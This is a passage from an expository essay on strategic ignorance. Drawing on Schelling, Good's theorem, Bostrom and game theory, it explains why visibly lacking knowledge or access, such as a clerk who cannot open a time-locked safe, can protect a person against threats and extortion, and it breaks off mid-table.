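# Strategic ignorance as protection against threats, and its smaller value to the stronger party

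## What it means to be better off not knowing

Strategic ignorance is choosing not to know something because of how other people will act if one knows it. The economist Thomas Schelling set out its logic in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), and shops use a closely related idea to deter robbers. In *Reducing Workplace Violence in Gas Stations and Convenience Stores* (2024), NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, tells employers to have staff drop cash into a safe often, mentions time-lock models that open only at certain hours, and recommends a sign saying that employees can't access the safe. The Los Angeles police's tip list, *Robbery Prevention*, gives wording for a sign on the front door: "Clerk Cannot Open the Time Lock Safe."

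The same police list tells clerks to comply with a robber's demands, and NIOSH wants employers to train workers not to fight back against someone who only wants money, so a clerk who could open the safe would open it. A clerk who can't open it can hand over only what is in the register, and a robber who believes the sign has no reason to threaten her for more. The shop has paid to make its staff less able to do something, and it expects to be better off. This seems odd, since more knowledge and more options usually seem harmless at worst. How can having less of either leave anyone better off, and does it do so for everyone?

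The clerk's ignorance is one kind of inability, which means not being able to do what an adversary demands, whether for lack of knowledge, access or authority. A clerk who doesn't know the safe's combination lacks knowledge, while one who knows it but must wait for the timer lacks access. Neither can open the safe when the robber demands it.

### What information is worth to someone deciding alone

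The value of a piece of information is how much better a person expects to do by deciding with it than without it. Suppose a prize of 100 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a player may open one. If she guesses, she wins half the time, so her expected winnings are 50. If a friend who saw the prize go in tells her which box to open, she wins 100 for certain. The information is therefore worth 100 − 50 = 50.

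The value of a tip depends on how reliable the friend is. If his tips are right 80 per cent of the time, following them brings her 80 on average, which is 30 more than the 50 she would get without them. If they are right half the time, a tip is worth nothing. If they are wrong 80 per cent of the time and she knows this, a tip is again worth 30, because she can open the other box. A tip that is right with probability q is worth 100 × max(q, 1 − q) − 50, which is never negative because the larger of q and 1 − q is at least one half.

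The formula holds because she can ignore what she hears. Without a tip, she has two plans: open the left box or open the right one. With a tip on its way, she has four: do as the friend says, do the opposite, open the left box whatever he says, or open the right box whatever he says. The last two are her original plans, so her best plan with the tip is at least as good as her best plan without it.

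The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967, and philosophers call the result Good's theorem. Let P(m) be the probability of hearing message m, and U(a | m) the expected payoff of act a after hearing it. Looking before deciding is worth Σ P(m) × max U(a | m), because the decider picks the best act for each message. Deciding without looking is worth max Σ P(m) × U(a | m), because she picks one act for all messages. One act for all messages cannot beat the best act for each. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants the highest total income and can set taxes state by state. Picking the best tax regime for each state gives a total at least as high as any single national regime would.

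This result depends on several assumptions, which Ahmed and Salow list. "Free" has to exclude every cost, including time and opportunity as well as money. The decider has to maximise expected payoff and revise her beliefs by the rules of probability. She has to learn exactly which one of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities is true. Looking may change her beliefs about the events on which the success of her acts depends, but it must not affect the events themselves.

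Philosophers dispute some of this even for a person who decides alone. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty positions, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. A bet on "even" and a bet on "odd" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. Without looking, she gives each bet a one-half chance of winning and buys neither. Suppose the hand is at 53. If she looks, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so she buys the bet on "even" and loses. The same happens at every position, so she can work out beforehand that looking will cost her 60 cents. She cannot correct for this afterwards because she does not know exactly what she has learned. If she knew that the possibilities she was left with were exactly 52, 53 and 54, she could infer 53.

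Their other case involves attitudes to risk. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people would rather have 5 million dollars if the number is from 2 to 11 than 1 million if it is from 1 to 11. Yet most also prefer a sure million to a gamble that pays 5 million on 2 to 11, 1 million on 12 to 100 and nothing on 1. Someone with both preferences might be offered a free chance to learn whether the number is above 11. If it is above 11, her choice doesn't affect her winnings in either pair. If it is 11 or lower, the two pairs become the same choice, so in at least one of them she must be open to the option she rejected before. Judged by her current preferences, she should decline the news when facing that pair. Her preferences violate expected-utility theory, but some decision theorists think they are reasonable.

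Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, also finds that the rule in favour of free evidence fails on non-classical decision theories, and on the view that people can have evidence without being able to tell that they have it. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, reports as lore the older opinion that in every apparent exception the evidence is not really free. This dispute is about how one person handles evidence and risk, and the example of the sign on the shop door does not depend on it. Even a clerk who reasons perfectly and reads clocks to the second may be better off not knowing the combination.

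### What changes when someone else reacts

In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on what advanced artificial agents would want, Bostrom (2012) defines the value of information in the same way and agrees that it is never negative in the formal model. He adds in a note that the model makes idealisations that are often false in practice. These include the assumptions that knowledge matters only as a means to other things and that agents cannot see what other agents know.

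To see why transparency matters, suppose the box game has a second party, the house, which pays the prize. Before the player chooses, the house can pay a fee of 60 to cancel the game, which leaves her with nothing. If she is choosing blind, the house expects to lose 50 by letting her play, so it doesn't cancel. If the friend has told her where the prize is, and the house can see that he has, it is certain to lose 100 by letting her play, so it pays the fee.

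| | Player does not know | Player knows, house unaware | Player knows, house sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the house does | lets her play | lets her play | cancels |
| Player's expected payoff | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| House's expected payoff | −50 | −100 | −60 |

A secret tip is still worth 50 to her, but a tip the house knows she has is worth 0 − 50 = −50. Promising to ignore it and choose at random no longer helps, because the house knows she will do better by opening the right box once the boxes are in front of her.

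The assumption about events fails because her payoff depends on whether the game takes place, and that depends on what the house can see she knows. Good's other conditions can all hold: the tip is free and exact, and she reasons faultlessly. Knowing hurts her only if the fee is between 50 and 100. Above 100, the house would never cancel, and the visible tip would again be worth 50. Below 50, the house would cancel whether or not she had the tip, so the tip would be worth nothing. Something similar can happen with advice. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows that an informed adviser can leave a defender worse off because the attacker knows of the adviser and reacts.

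### Threats, commitments and equilibrium

A robber threatens the clerk or leaves her alone depending on what she can do. A threat is a declared intention to do harm unless a demand is met, and carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, gives the example of someone who says he will blow both of you to bits unless you close the window. He proposes calling it a "warning" when the speaker would want to carry out the act anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is warning him, but if she says that she will shoot him, she is normally threatening him.

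Most demands at gunpoint are threats in this sense, because a robber who shoots a clerk after she refuses still has no money and faces a much longer sentence. Some robbers may be vengeful enough to shoot anyway, and their words are closer to a warning. Extortion is using a threat to obtain something one has no claim to, and compliance is the target giving it up.

A threat is credible if its target has good reason to believe that the threatener would carry it out. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that if a threat is useful only for influencing the other person's choice, there is no general reason to expect the threatener to want to carry it out after that choice is made. Promises have the same weakness, which is why the house does not trust the player who swears to pick a box at random.

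One way round the difficulty is a commitment device, a step that removes or penalises some of one's own later choices so that others expect one to act differently. In the 1956 essay, Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. At any higher price he would gain less than 4,000 on the house and forfeit 5,000, so he would rather walk away. The seller, who knows about the bet, has to accept 16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has profited by making some of his own options worse. Schelling also counts the time lock on a bank vault as a device of this kind.

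One way to predict how people will act when each is trying to anticipate the other is to look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Myerson's case for using it as a prediction is that a forecast that is not an equilibrium could not be common belief, since at least one player who believed it would do something else. In the box game with a visible tip, it is an equilibrium for the house to cancel and for her to plan to open the right box if it did not. It is not an equilibrium for the house to let her play and for her to pick at random, because she gains by opening the right box. A game can have more than one equilibrium. In an example of Myerson's, two friendly people get 50 each and two aggressive people get 20 each, but when a friendly person meets an aggressive one, the friendly person gets 0 and the aggressive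 one gets 40. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria, since in neither does anyone gain by being the only one to change.

A player is better off not knowing something if her equilibrium payoff is higher in the game where she does not know it than in the game where she knows it and others know that she does. If a game has several equilibria, the comparison can depend on which one people expect.

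People also avoid knowledge for reasons that aren't strategic. Learning takes time and effort, and a creature may stop doing it. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. A patient may refuse a genetic test because the result would distress her, and a shopper may avoid asking how a factory treats its workers so that he can buy the shirt without guilt. A rough test for strategic ignorance is whether the person would accept the information if nobody else could ever find out that they had it. The player in the box game would then accept the tip, while the patient would still refuse the test.

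Two claims follow that need testing. The first is that ignorance can protect people. Someone who visibly cannot learn or reach a thing is safer from threats over it, by enough to make up for the lost benefits of knowing. The second is that ignorance protects the stronger party less. The visible tip hurt the player because the house could take away everything she stood to win and was willing to accept what it would lose by doing so. A party that depends little on what its adversaries do has less to fear from their reactions, and it may benefit as much as anyone from knowing where the prize is.

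## How ignorance or inability defeats a threat

A small example can help check the claim that ignorance can protect people. A keeper looks after a safe that holds 100, and an extortionist wants the money. If she hands it over, she loses 100 and he gains 100. If she refuses, he can harm her, in which case she would lose 300 and he would lose 50 through effort and legal risk. If he leaves her alone, neither gains or loses anything. The numbers are illustrative and cover everything the two people care about, so the 300 includes pain and fear.

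### Solving the example backwards

Game theorists solve such problems backwards, working out what the last person to act would do and using that to predict the choice before it. Here the extortionist acts last. If the keeper has refused, harming her would cost him 50 and bring him nothing, so he would do better to walk away. She can foresee this, so she refuses, and he can foresee her refusal, so he has no reason to threaten her. An extortionist who considers only his costs and gains, and who cannot commit himself to carrying out a threat, is therefore harmless to her whether or not she can open the safe.

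The extortionist needs a commitment device to make his threat credible. Schelling suggests that he could stake his reputation on the threat, sign a contract with a third party, or delegate it to an agent who is paid according to whether he carries it out and who bears none of the further costs. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968, RAND Corporation) also lists leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational.

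Suppose the extortionist bets an accomplice 60 that he will harm anyone who refuses him. If the keeper refused, walking away would now cost him 60 and harming her would cost him 50, so he would harm her. She knows about the bet, so she expects to lose 300 by refusing and 100 by paying, and she pays. The extortionist gains 100 by threatening her and nothing by leaving her alone, so he threatens her. She may pay even if she isn't certain that he would carry out the threat. If she thinks he would do so with probability p, refusing costs her 300p on average, so she pays whenever p is above one third.

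Now suppose she does not know the combination and he can see that she doesn't. No threat can make her pay. If he binds himself to a threat anyway, he ends up harming her and losing 50 himself, so he does better to leave her alone.

| | Keeper can open the safe | Keeper visibly cannot |
|---|---|---|
| If he makes a binding threat | She pays: keeper −100, extortionist +100 | She cannot pay and he harms her: keeper −300, extortionist −50 |
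| If he leaves her alone | 0 for both | 0 for both |
| What he does | Threatens her | Leaves her alone |

Being visibly unable to open the safe is worth 100 to her if an extortionist is sure to come. She should prefer not to know the combination unless knowing it would save her at least 100 in ordinary business.

Paying can cost more than the contents of the safe. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay, points out that giving in also encourages other people to make threats. Suppose the shop refills the safe, each payment brings another demand with probability r, and a refusal ends the demands. Paying every time then costs her 100/(1 − r) on average. If r is one half, that is 200, so she still pays, and being unable to pay would save her 200. If r is above two thirds, paying costs more than 300, so she would rather refuse, and an extortionist who understood this would not threaten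 her.

The keeper could also deter the extortionist even if she knew the combination, by making a bet like the house buyer's. If she had to forfeit 250 to a third party whenever she paid, she would lose 350 by paying and 300 by refusing, so she would refuse. The forfeit deters him only if he believes that she would accept 300 of harm and that nobody will release her from the forfeit. When she is unable to pay, he needs to believe less, because her resolve doesn't matter. Schelling remarks that it is easier to prove something true than something false, so a clerk who really can't open the safe should find it easier to prove this than one who is pretending.

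*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, a companion essay, gives three rules of thumb for when extortion works well. The extortionist should stand to gain more than he risks, paying should cost the victim less than the extra loss from refusing, and the harm should hurt the victim more than it costs the extortionist. The keeper who can open the safe is a good target by all three rules. The extortionist stands to gain 100 and risks 50, paying costs her 100 while refusing would cost a further 200, and the harm costs her six times what it costs him. Once she can't open the safe, he has nothing to gain, and according to the essay, one unfavourable condition is enough to make extortion infeasible.

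Schelling would reject the rule about relative harm. He notes that a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and may succeed if the other driver believes him. In the example, even if harming the keeper cost the extortionist 400, she would still pay if he had bound himself beyond doubt to do it, and he would never bear that cost. The cost matters when something may go wrong, a case Schelling considers in *The Strategy of Conflict*. If the keeper refuses with probability e because she panics or misunderstands, the extortionist expects 100(1 − e) − 50e from threatening her, which is positive if e is below two thirds. If harming her costs him 400 instead of 50, e has to be below one fifth. So the rule is a fair guide to which threats are worth making when people err, but a threat that breaks it can still work.

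### The steps between a threat and a payment

The extortionist in the example found the keeper and spoke to her. She understood and believed him, she was able to do what he asked, and he could tell whether she had done it. If he had known that any of these steps would fail, the threat would have been useless to him. Schelling's 1956 essay describes a way to break each step, often in a footnote.

A threat fails if it can't reach its target. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he can't find at home, and a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he can't reach the victim's friends or relatives. Schelling suggests a law that would confine the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, though he admits it may be impractical. A kidnapper who knew of the law would expect no ransom and so would have less reason to take anyone. The law would help only by deterring kidnappings.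 It would not help someone already kidnapped, because the people who wanted to pay for her release couldn't do so. A kidnapper might also get around the law if he could wait until the authorities released the relatives.

Sometimes a threat becomes possible only because the victim makes herself known. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling gives an example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo intends to kill a prisoner and has no reason to torture him. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo proposes that she sleep with him. She declines, and he threatens to torture her brother unless she gives in. Torture was of no use to him until somebody who cared about the prisoner could hear the threat. She would have been better off staying away, or disappearing into a crowd before he spoke. Schelling explains the rotation of watchmen and police officers partly in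 this way. If an employer moves them around or assigns them in random pairs, criminals find it harder to bribe or threaten them.

Negotiators can be immune to a threat because they lack the authority to respond to it. Suppose two countries are negotiating over tariffs on cheese and cars, and one could get a better deal by threatening a punitive tariff on something else. The threat fails if the other country's representatives have no instructions that let them consider other goods. Schelling illustrates the point with two small games. In one, the players' interests conflict, and neither can threaten the other with anything worse than the outcome they would reach anyway. In the other, both want the same result. If they play the two together, one player can threaten to spoil the game they agree about unless the other gives way in the game they disagree about. A player who fears this should keep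 the games separate, or give each to a different agent whose pay depends on that game alone.

The target also has to understand the threat. A parent's threat to give a crying child something to cry about fails if the child is crying too loudly to hear it, and Schelling suspects that children know this. He applies the idea to soldiers facing a mob. Local police live among the rioters and can read a tacit threat of later violence or ostracism, while troops from elsewhere may miss it. He thinks this helps to explain why state troops quelled the Detroit race riot of 1943 when the local police could not, and why foreign-language troops have succeeded against local uprisings. This is conjecture, since such troops may also have differed from the police in numbers, weapons or sympathies. He advises soldiers to show that no message is getting through by not catching anyone's eye or blushing at jeers.

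For the threat to work, the keeper also has to believe it. A person who seems too obstinate to heed a threat, or unable to understand it, may deter someone from making one. According to Schelling, real obstinacy or disbelief may work best because it is more convincing than an act. This protection is dangerous, though, because if the extortionist commits himself to the threat anyway, a keeper who doesn't believe him refuses and loses 300 instead of 100.

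A target who believes a threat can also defeat it by arranging in advance to share the loss. If the extortionist threatened to wreck the shop, and insurance would repay 250 of the 300 loss, refusing would cost the keeper 50 and paying would cost her 100, so she would refuse. This works only for harm that money can repair.

Most of the devices in the essay work at the next step, by removing the target's ability to comply. Some lorries carried the notice "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control", which Schelling compares to the vault's time lock. He also mentions a rule at Yale, where he taught, that instructors could not change a course grade once they had recorded it, so students had nothing to gain by pressing them for a better one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he adds the cheque that needs several signatures. One frightened signatory can't release the money, so the extortionist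 has to find and frighten the others as well.

Police tickets work a little differently. Some forces issued numbered tickets that an officer could not erase, and the officer could write down the car's licence number before speaking to the driver. By the time the driver could threaten him, the officer had already done what the driver wanted to prevent and could not undo it. Schelling calls acting before the threat the target's best defence, because the threatener then has neither an incentive nor a commitment to retaliate. A furious driver might still hit the officer, but would gain only revenge.

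Finally, the extortionist has to be able to check what the target did. A robber can count the cash, but a vote is harder to check. Suppose a thug threatens to beat a voter unless she votes for his candidate. If he can't see her ballot, he is equally likely to beat her however she votes, so she may as well vote as she likes. Since he can work this out too, he has no use for the threat. As Schelling stresses, the secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters were free to show their ballots, the thug could order her to show hers. In return for this protection, she loses the power to sell her vote.

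Schelling notes that a secret ballot hides individual votes but not the result, so a briber may still pay the voters if his candidate wins. A thug could likewise threaten to punish a whole village if the count went against him. The threat might work in a small village, but it would influence each villager less as the village grew, because she would know that her own vote was unlikely to decide the result. Being unable to make a binding promise can protect people for a similar reason, since an extortionist can't usefully demand a promise that nobody can enforce.

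### Four kinds of inability

A keeper may not be a useful target because she lacks a fact, a skill, the message itself, or access and authority. Each lack protects her against different demands, and an extortionist would get around each one differently.

| What the keeper lacks | What this protects her against | How an extortionist might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as the combination | Demands to reveal the fact or to do anything that requires it | Make her find it out, or threaten someone who knows it |
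| A skill, such as cracking a safe | Demands for work that requires the skill | Bring instructions, or wait while she learns |
| The threat, because no message reached her | Every demand, for as long as she is out of reach | Find another way to reach her |
| Access or authority, because of a timer or a second signature | Demands for what she can't reach or approve, however much she knows | Wait for the timer, or threaten whoever has the authority |

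*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests that people could make themselves poor targets by accumulating things that an extortionist can't use, such as knowledge. In its example, Alice can press a button that annuls Bob's doctorate and erases his memory of it, but she can't extort him because he can't hand over a doctorate as he could money. That is reasonable for skills and qualifications, which are slow to pass on, but a safe's combination is also knowledge and takes a few seconds to say. Even a skill exposes its owner to demands for work. An extortionist can force a locksmith to open a lock, but can't force someone who never learned the trade and can't quickly be taught it.

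Not hearing the threat gives the broadest protection while it lasts, but it is fragile, because the keeper could open the safe if she learned what the extortionist wanted. It protects her only if he realises that he can't reach her, and while she is out of reach she also misses messages she would like to receive.

Of the four, a lack of access often requires the keeper to give up the least, because she need not lose much of what she knows. A clerk with a time lock can still open the safe when the timer allows, which is good enough for most business. A lack of authority usually means that somebody else has the authority. Schelling observes that most contractual commitments move the negotiation to a third party, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or have less reason to give in. An extortionist may give up if the second signatory is abroad and doesn't take calls, but little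 changes if she sits in the next room.

### Bostrom's blackmail victim and blindfolded driver

Ignorance can also help the person who makes a threat. In *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of ways true information can do harm, Bostrom (2011) covers both uses with the term "commitment hazard". He defines this as the risk that getting some information will weaken a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. His two examples are about blackmail and the game of chicken.

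A blackmailer has an incriminating letter and wants money for keeping it private. Bostrom points out that the blackmail can't happen while the target is unaware of the material. Suppose the numbers are the same as the keeper's, so that publication would cost the target 300 and the blackmailer 50, and he wants 100. Until she hears of the letter, she certainly won't pay, and he would lose 50 by publishing it and gain nothing. Once she knows of it and believes he would publish, she would rather pay 100 than lose 300.

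But the blackmailer can end the victim's ignorance by sending her a copy, and he wants to, because he can't collect until she knows. She is safe only while something prevents him from reaching or convincing her. The keeper's ignorance of the combination is more reliable protection, since the extortionist doesn't know the combination either and can't supply it. In terms of the four kinds, the blackmail victim has not received the threat, and the keeper lacks a fact she needs to comply.

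Bostrom distinguishes this from a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which a person's knowledge turns somebody into her adversary. When Stalin's second wife died in 1932, apparently by suicide, the official cause was appendicitis, and the people who had found the body and knew the truth were in grave danger. Someone who wants to silence a witness gains from the harm itself, not from bargaining with her, so being unable to meet a demand would not protect her. She would be safer if she had never learned the secret.

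In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Suppose that a driver who swerves alone loses 10 and the other gains 10, both get 0 if they swerve together, and each loses 100 in a crash. A driver who can see the road will swerve at the last moment if the other doesn't, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. Her opponent knows this, so he has little reason to believe her promise to drive straight on. In Bostrom's example, a game theorist puts on a blindfold, so she can't tell how far away the other car is and can't reliably swerve at the last moment. An opponent who sees the blindfold and expects her to keep going will swerve, because he would rather lose 10 than 100, and she gains 10.

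The keeper's ignorance blocks a threat against her, while the driver's makes her own threat credible. The keeper removes the extortionist's reason to start and keeps what she already had. The driver takes something from her opponent by making him the only one who can prevent a crash. Her move is also more dangerous if both sides use it, since two blindfolded drivers may well crash, whereas two keepers who don't know the combinations to their safes do each other no harm. The blindfold is also imperfect, because a frightened driver can still turn the wheel early. An article in the New Statesman mentions the more drastic step of throwing the steering wheel out of the window, along with pretending to be drunk, and observes that the logic of the game encouraged behaviour that made it more dangerous.

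Being unreachable can also help a person who is making commitments. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter in a society where signing an offer makes it final. One is known to be unable to receive letters, so no commitment by the other can deter him from signing his own offer. The other has to hold back, or both may sign incompatible offers and lose the deal.

Ignorance of one's own future behaviour can have a similar effect. Nobody would believe a nuclear power that threatened a first strike over a minor dispute. It can more credibly threaten to start a conventional skirmish that might get out of hand, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Bostrom considers a case where country A learns how it would behave in a crisis, and country B knows only that A has learned this. B could reason that A would be less likely to provoke a crisis if it knew the crisis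 would end in nuclear war. So if A does threaten to provoke one, it probably knows that the fighting would stay limited. B then has less reason to give in than if A were also ignorant, even though B has learned nothing directly about how A would act.

### Weakness as bargaining strength

Schelling generalises these cases into the claim that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". One of his examples is a union that wants 2 dollars an hour and expects management to offer 1.60. Before the talks, its officials persuade the members that the company can afford 2 dollars, and perhaps that any negotiator who settles for much less is incompetent. If the officials then accepted a lower figure, they could lose control of the members or lose their jobs. Management faces a strike that the negotiators can't call off, because the union's own campaign took away their power to do so.

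A government negotiating abroad gets a similar advantage if its legislature has fixed its position by law and won't meet again in time to change it. Schelling also cites the economist Arthur Smithies, who used "coercive deficiency" for the tactic of spending a year's budget so early that the need for more money becomes irresistible.

The explanation comes from the legal doctrine of "last clear chance". Two people may both have contributed to a collision, but one may still have been able to prevent it after the other no longer could. Similarly, a bargainer who gives up her ability to concede leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid a breakdown, and the other side concedes because a breakdown would be worse. She loses only the ability to concede, just as the union negotiators can't accept $1.60 but can still accept $2, and the members can still strike. If the members couldn't strike,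 management would have no reason to pay more.

At the start of the essay, Schelling limits the argument to bargaining over a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no agreement. A bargainer who visibly can't accept the less favourable part of that range may get one of the more favourable outcomes. If she can accept only outcomes outside the range, there is no deal. The house buyer's bet, for example, keeps him from paying more than 16,000 dollars for a house he values at 20,000. If another buyer has offered the seller 17,000, the seller turns him down. Without the bet he could have offered 17,500 and gained 2,500. Schelling lists this risk of demanding more than the other side can concede among the common features of his examples. He also observes that both sides may be able to use the tactic, though seldom equally well.

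*Factors of extortion scenarios* compares extortion to bargaining over gains from trade. Once the extortionist has committed himself to harming the keeper if she refuses to pay, any payment below 300 leaves her better off than refusing, and any payment at all leaves him better off than carrying out the threat. If the keeper can't open the safe, no payment is possible, so the extortionist has no reason to create the danger.

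This protects her only if he needs her agreement. Suppose he could drill the safe open at a cost of 40. He would then gain 60 without her help, and she would lose the 100 whether or not she knew the combination. The sign on the door would still spare her the threat, since he would gain nothing by frightening someone who can't help him.

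## What game theory proves about information that hurts its owner

The keeper does better without the combination because the extortionist can see that she lacks it and changes his plans. Mattsson and colleagues give a simple game with the same feature. There are two equally likely states of the world. A defender guesses the state or declines to guess, and an attacker simultaneously chooses L or R. Each cell of the table gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's.

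| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

A defender who doesn't know the state would guess right half the time, so guessing would give her −4 on average against L and −3 against R. Declining gives her 1 against L and 3 against R, so she declines whatever the attacker does. He can work this out, so he plays R, which gives him 1 and her 3.

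Now suppose an AI adviser sees the state and tells her privately, and the attacker knows about the adviser. A correct guess pays her 1 more than declining against either move, so she guesses. The attacker expects this and plays L, because L pays him 1 and R would pay him nothing. She gets 2. Mattsson and colleagues state that the adviser strictly lowers the defender's payoff in both states, even though it chooses its message to help her. The attacker gets 1 with or without the adviser, so he gains nothing from her loss.

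She would get 3 again if the attacker believed her promise to decline, but she would gain 1 by breaking it. Mattsson and colleagues note that the adviser could restore the old outcome by committing in advance to an uninformative message. Conitzer (2016) remarks in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that a player who can commit to a strategy the other side observes sometimes gains and never loses.

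An unreliable tip would do her no harm, because she wouldn't act on it. If the adviser were right nine times in ten, she would still decline and get 3. If the tip is right with probability q, guessing against R gives her 4q − 10(1 − q), which beats 3 only when q is above 13/14, or about 93 per cent. A tip slightly better than that hurts her more than a perfect one. At 95 per cent she guesses no matter what the attacker does, he plays L, and she gets 1.4 on average, compared with 2 for a perfect tip and 3 for none.

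### News that reaches other people

Seeman (2013), in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, credits two older works with showing that information can lower a player's payoff in equilibrium. One is a 1971 article by the economist Jack Hirshleifer on the private and social value of information. His best-known case concerns insurance and news that everybody hears. Suppose that one farmer earns 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry year, that her neighbour earns the reverse, and that wet and dry years are equally likely. Both dislike risk, so they agree before the season to share their earnings, and each is sure of 50. If a reliable forecast comes out before they sign, whichever farmer expects a good year refuses. Before hearing the forecast, each therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, the risk they wanted to escape. The same forecast would do no harm if it came out after they had signed.

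*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with 4,000 commuters who have two routes to work. Each route has a stretch that takes 45 minutes whatever the traffic and a stretch that takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, and the journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A new road, which takes 4 minutes, joins the two stretches that can jam. When it is open, every driver uses both of them and the journey takes 40 + 4 + 40 = 84 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back to an old route, which would now take 85 minutes. Suppose the new road is open one day in ten. If drivers can't tell which day it is, they ignore the road and take 65 minutes. If they have reliable news of when it is open, they take 84 minutes on those days, and every driver's average rises to 66.9 minutes, even though no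 driver is trying to harm another.

The other work is *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990), by Kamien, Tauman and Zamir. They imagine an outsider, the "maven", who takes no part in a game but knows something that matters to its players. They ask which outcomes the maven could make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, cite this work for the point that players may prefer to drop information that bears on their payoffs.

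A card game shows how information can hurt its owner. A dealer draws a card, and two players take turns saying aloud whether it is red or black. If they name the same colour, each gets 2. If they differ, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the opposite colour, because this wins 6 half the time, and each player expects 3. If the first player has looked and the second knows it, the second copies her, and each gets 2. She can't do better by naming the wrong colour, since he would copy that too. Both players therefore expect more if the card stays face down.

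Sometimes the information that hurts the defender is about her own strength. In another game from Mattsson and colleagues, she is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses how hard to attack.

| Attacker's choice | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in force | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Attack lightly | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Stay away | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker who can't tell whether she is strong or weak expects 0.5 from attacking in force, 1.5 from attacking lightly and 1 from staying away. He attacks lightly, and she gets 2. Suppose she also has an adviser who can publish proof of her strength and who always does what is best for her at the time. If she is strong, the adviser publishes, the attacker stays away, and she gets 3. The attacker therefore takes silence to mean that she is weak and attacks in force, which gives her −10. Her average falls from 2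 to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5. She would do better if the adviser never published, but the adviser can't commit to that, because publishing is best for her once she turns out to be strong.

### Information that nobody knows one has

In the card game, the commute and the guessing game, a player who learned the same facts in secret would gain. The card player who peeked unnoticed would name the true colour, her opponent would name the other, and she would get 6 instead of 3. A driver who alone knew that the new road was open would reach work in 44 minutes. The defender with a secret adviser would get 4, because the attacker would still play R. As Seeman reports, Abraham Neyman proved in 1991 that new information can't reduce a player's equilibrium payoff if the other players don't know she has it. The others act on what they know, which hasn't changed, so she, much like a lone decider, could get her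 old payoff by acting as she did before.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that a game in which a player is uninformed should not be compared with one in which everybody knows she is informed, because they are different games. When he places both situations inside one larger game and compares them there, the player who learns more is never worse off.

Suppose the attacker in the guessing game isn't sure whether the defender knows the state. If he thinks the probability that she does is z, his expected payoff is z from L and 1 − z from R, so he plays L when z is above one half.

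| Attacker's belief that she knows the state | His move | Her payoff if she knows | Her payoff if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one half | R | 4 | 3 |
| Above one half | L | 2 | 1 |

Whatever the attacker believes, the defender does better by 1 if she knows. Her payoff falls only if his belief changes too, from 3 when he correctly believes she doesn't know to 2 when he correctly believes she does. Neyman is right that this comparison changes her knowledge and his belief together, but so does a public decision about whether to hire an adviser, so 3 and 2 are the payoffs she is choosing between. If her choice had no effect on the attacker's belief, she should always hire the adviser. Seeman defends comparing two games in a similar way, arguing that the change he studies is the main difference between them and causes all the others.

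### How often more information hurts

Bertschinger and colleagues study how often information hurts the player who receives it. They treat information as reaching a player through a channel with adjustable error rates, and measure the amount it carries with a single number. They then check whether small changes to the error rates move that number and the player's expected payoff together. Unless the change that raises the payoff fastest is in exactly the same direction as the change that raises the information fastest, some other change increases the information and lowers the payoff. The two directions almost never coincide, so such changes exist in nearly every game, including games of pure conflict and decisions made by one person.

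This is consistent with the rule that information can't hurt a lone decider, because the rule compares a source only with a noisier version of itself, while Bertschinger and colleagues allow any change in the errors. In one of their decision problems, a risky act yields 1 in a good state and −2 in a bad one, a safe act yields 0, and the states are equally likely. One test wrongly signals "good" in 10 per cent of bad cases and "bad" in 30 per cent of good ones. A second test makes these errors in 25 and 5 per cent of cases. The second test is wrong less often, 15 per cent of the time instead of 20, and by the usual measure it carries more information, about 0.42 bits against 0.30. But it more often signals "good" in bad cases, the error that loses 2, so acting on it yields 0.225 on average, against 0.25 for the first test. Someone who prefers the first test is choosing between kinds of error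 and has no strategic reason to avoid knowledge.

Their results on two-player games bear more directly on strategic ignorance. One of these games is a simplified contest between two manufacturers, a leader and a follower.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays L | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays R | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

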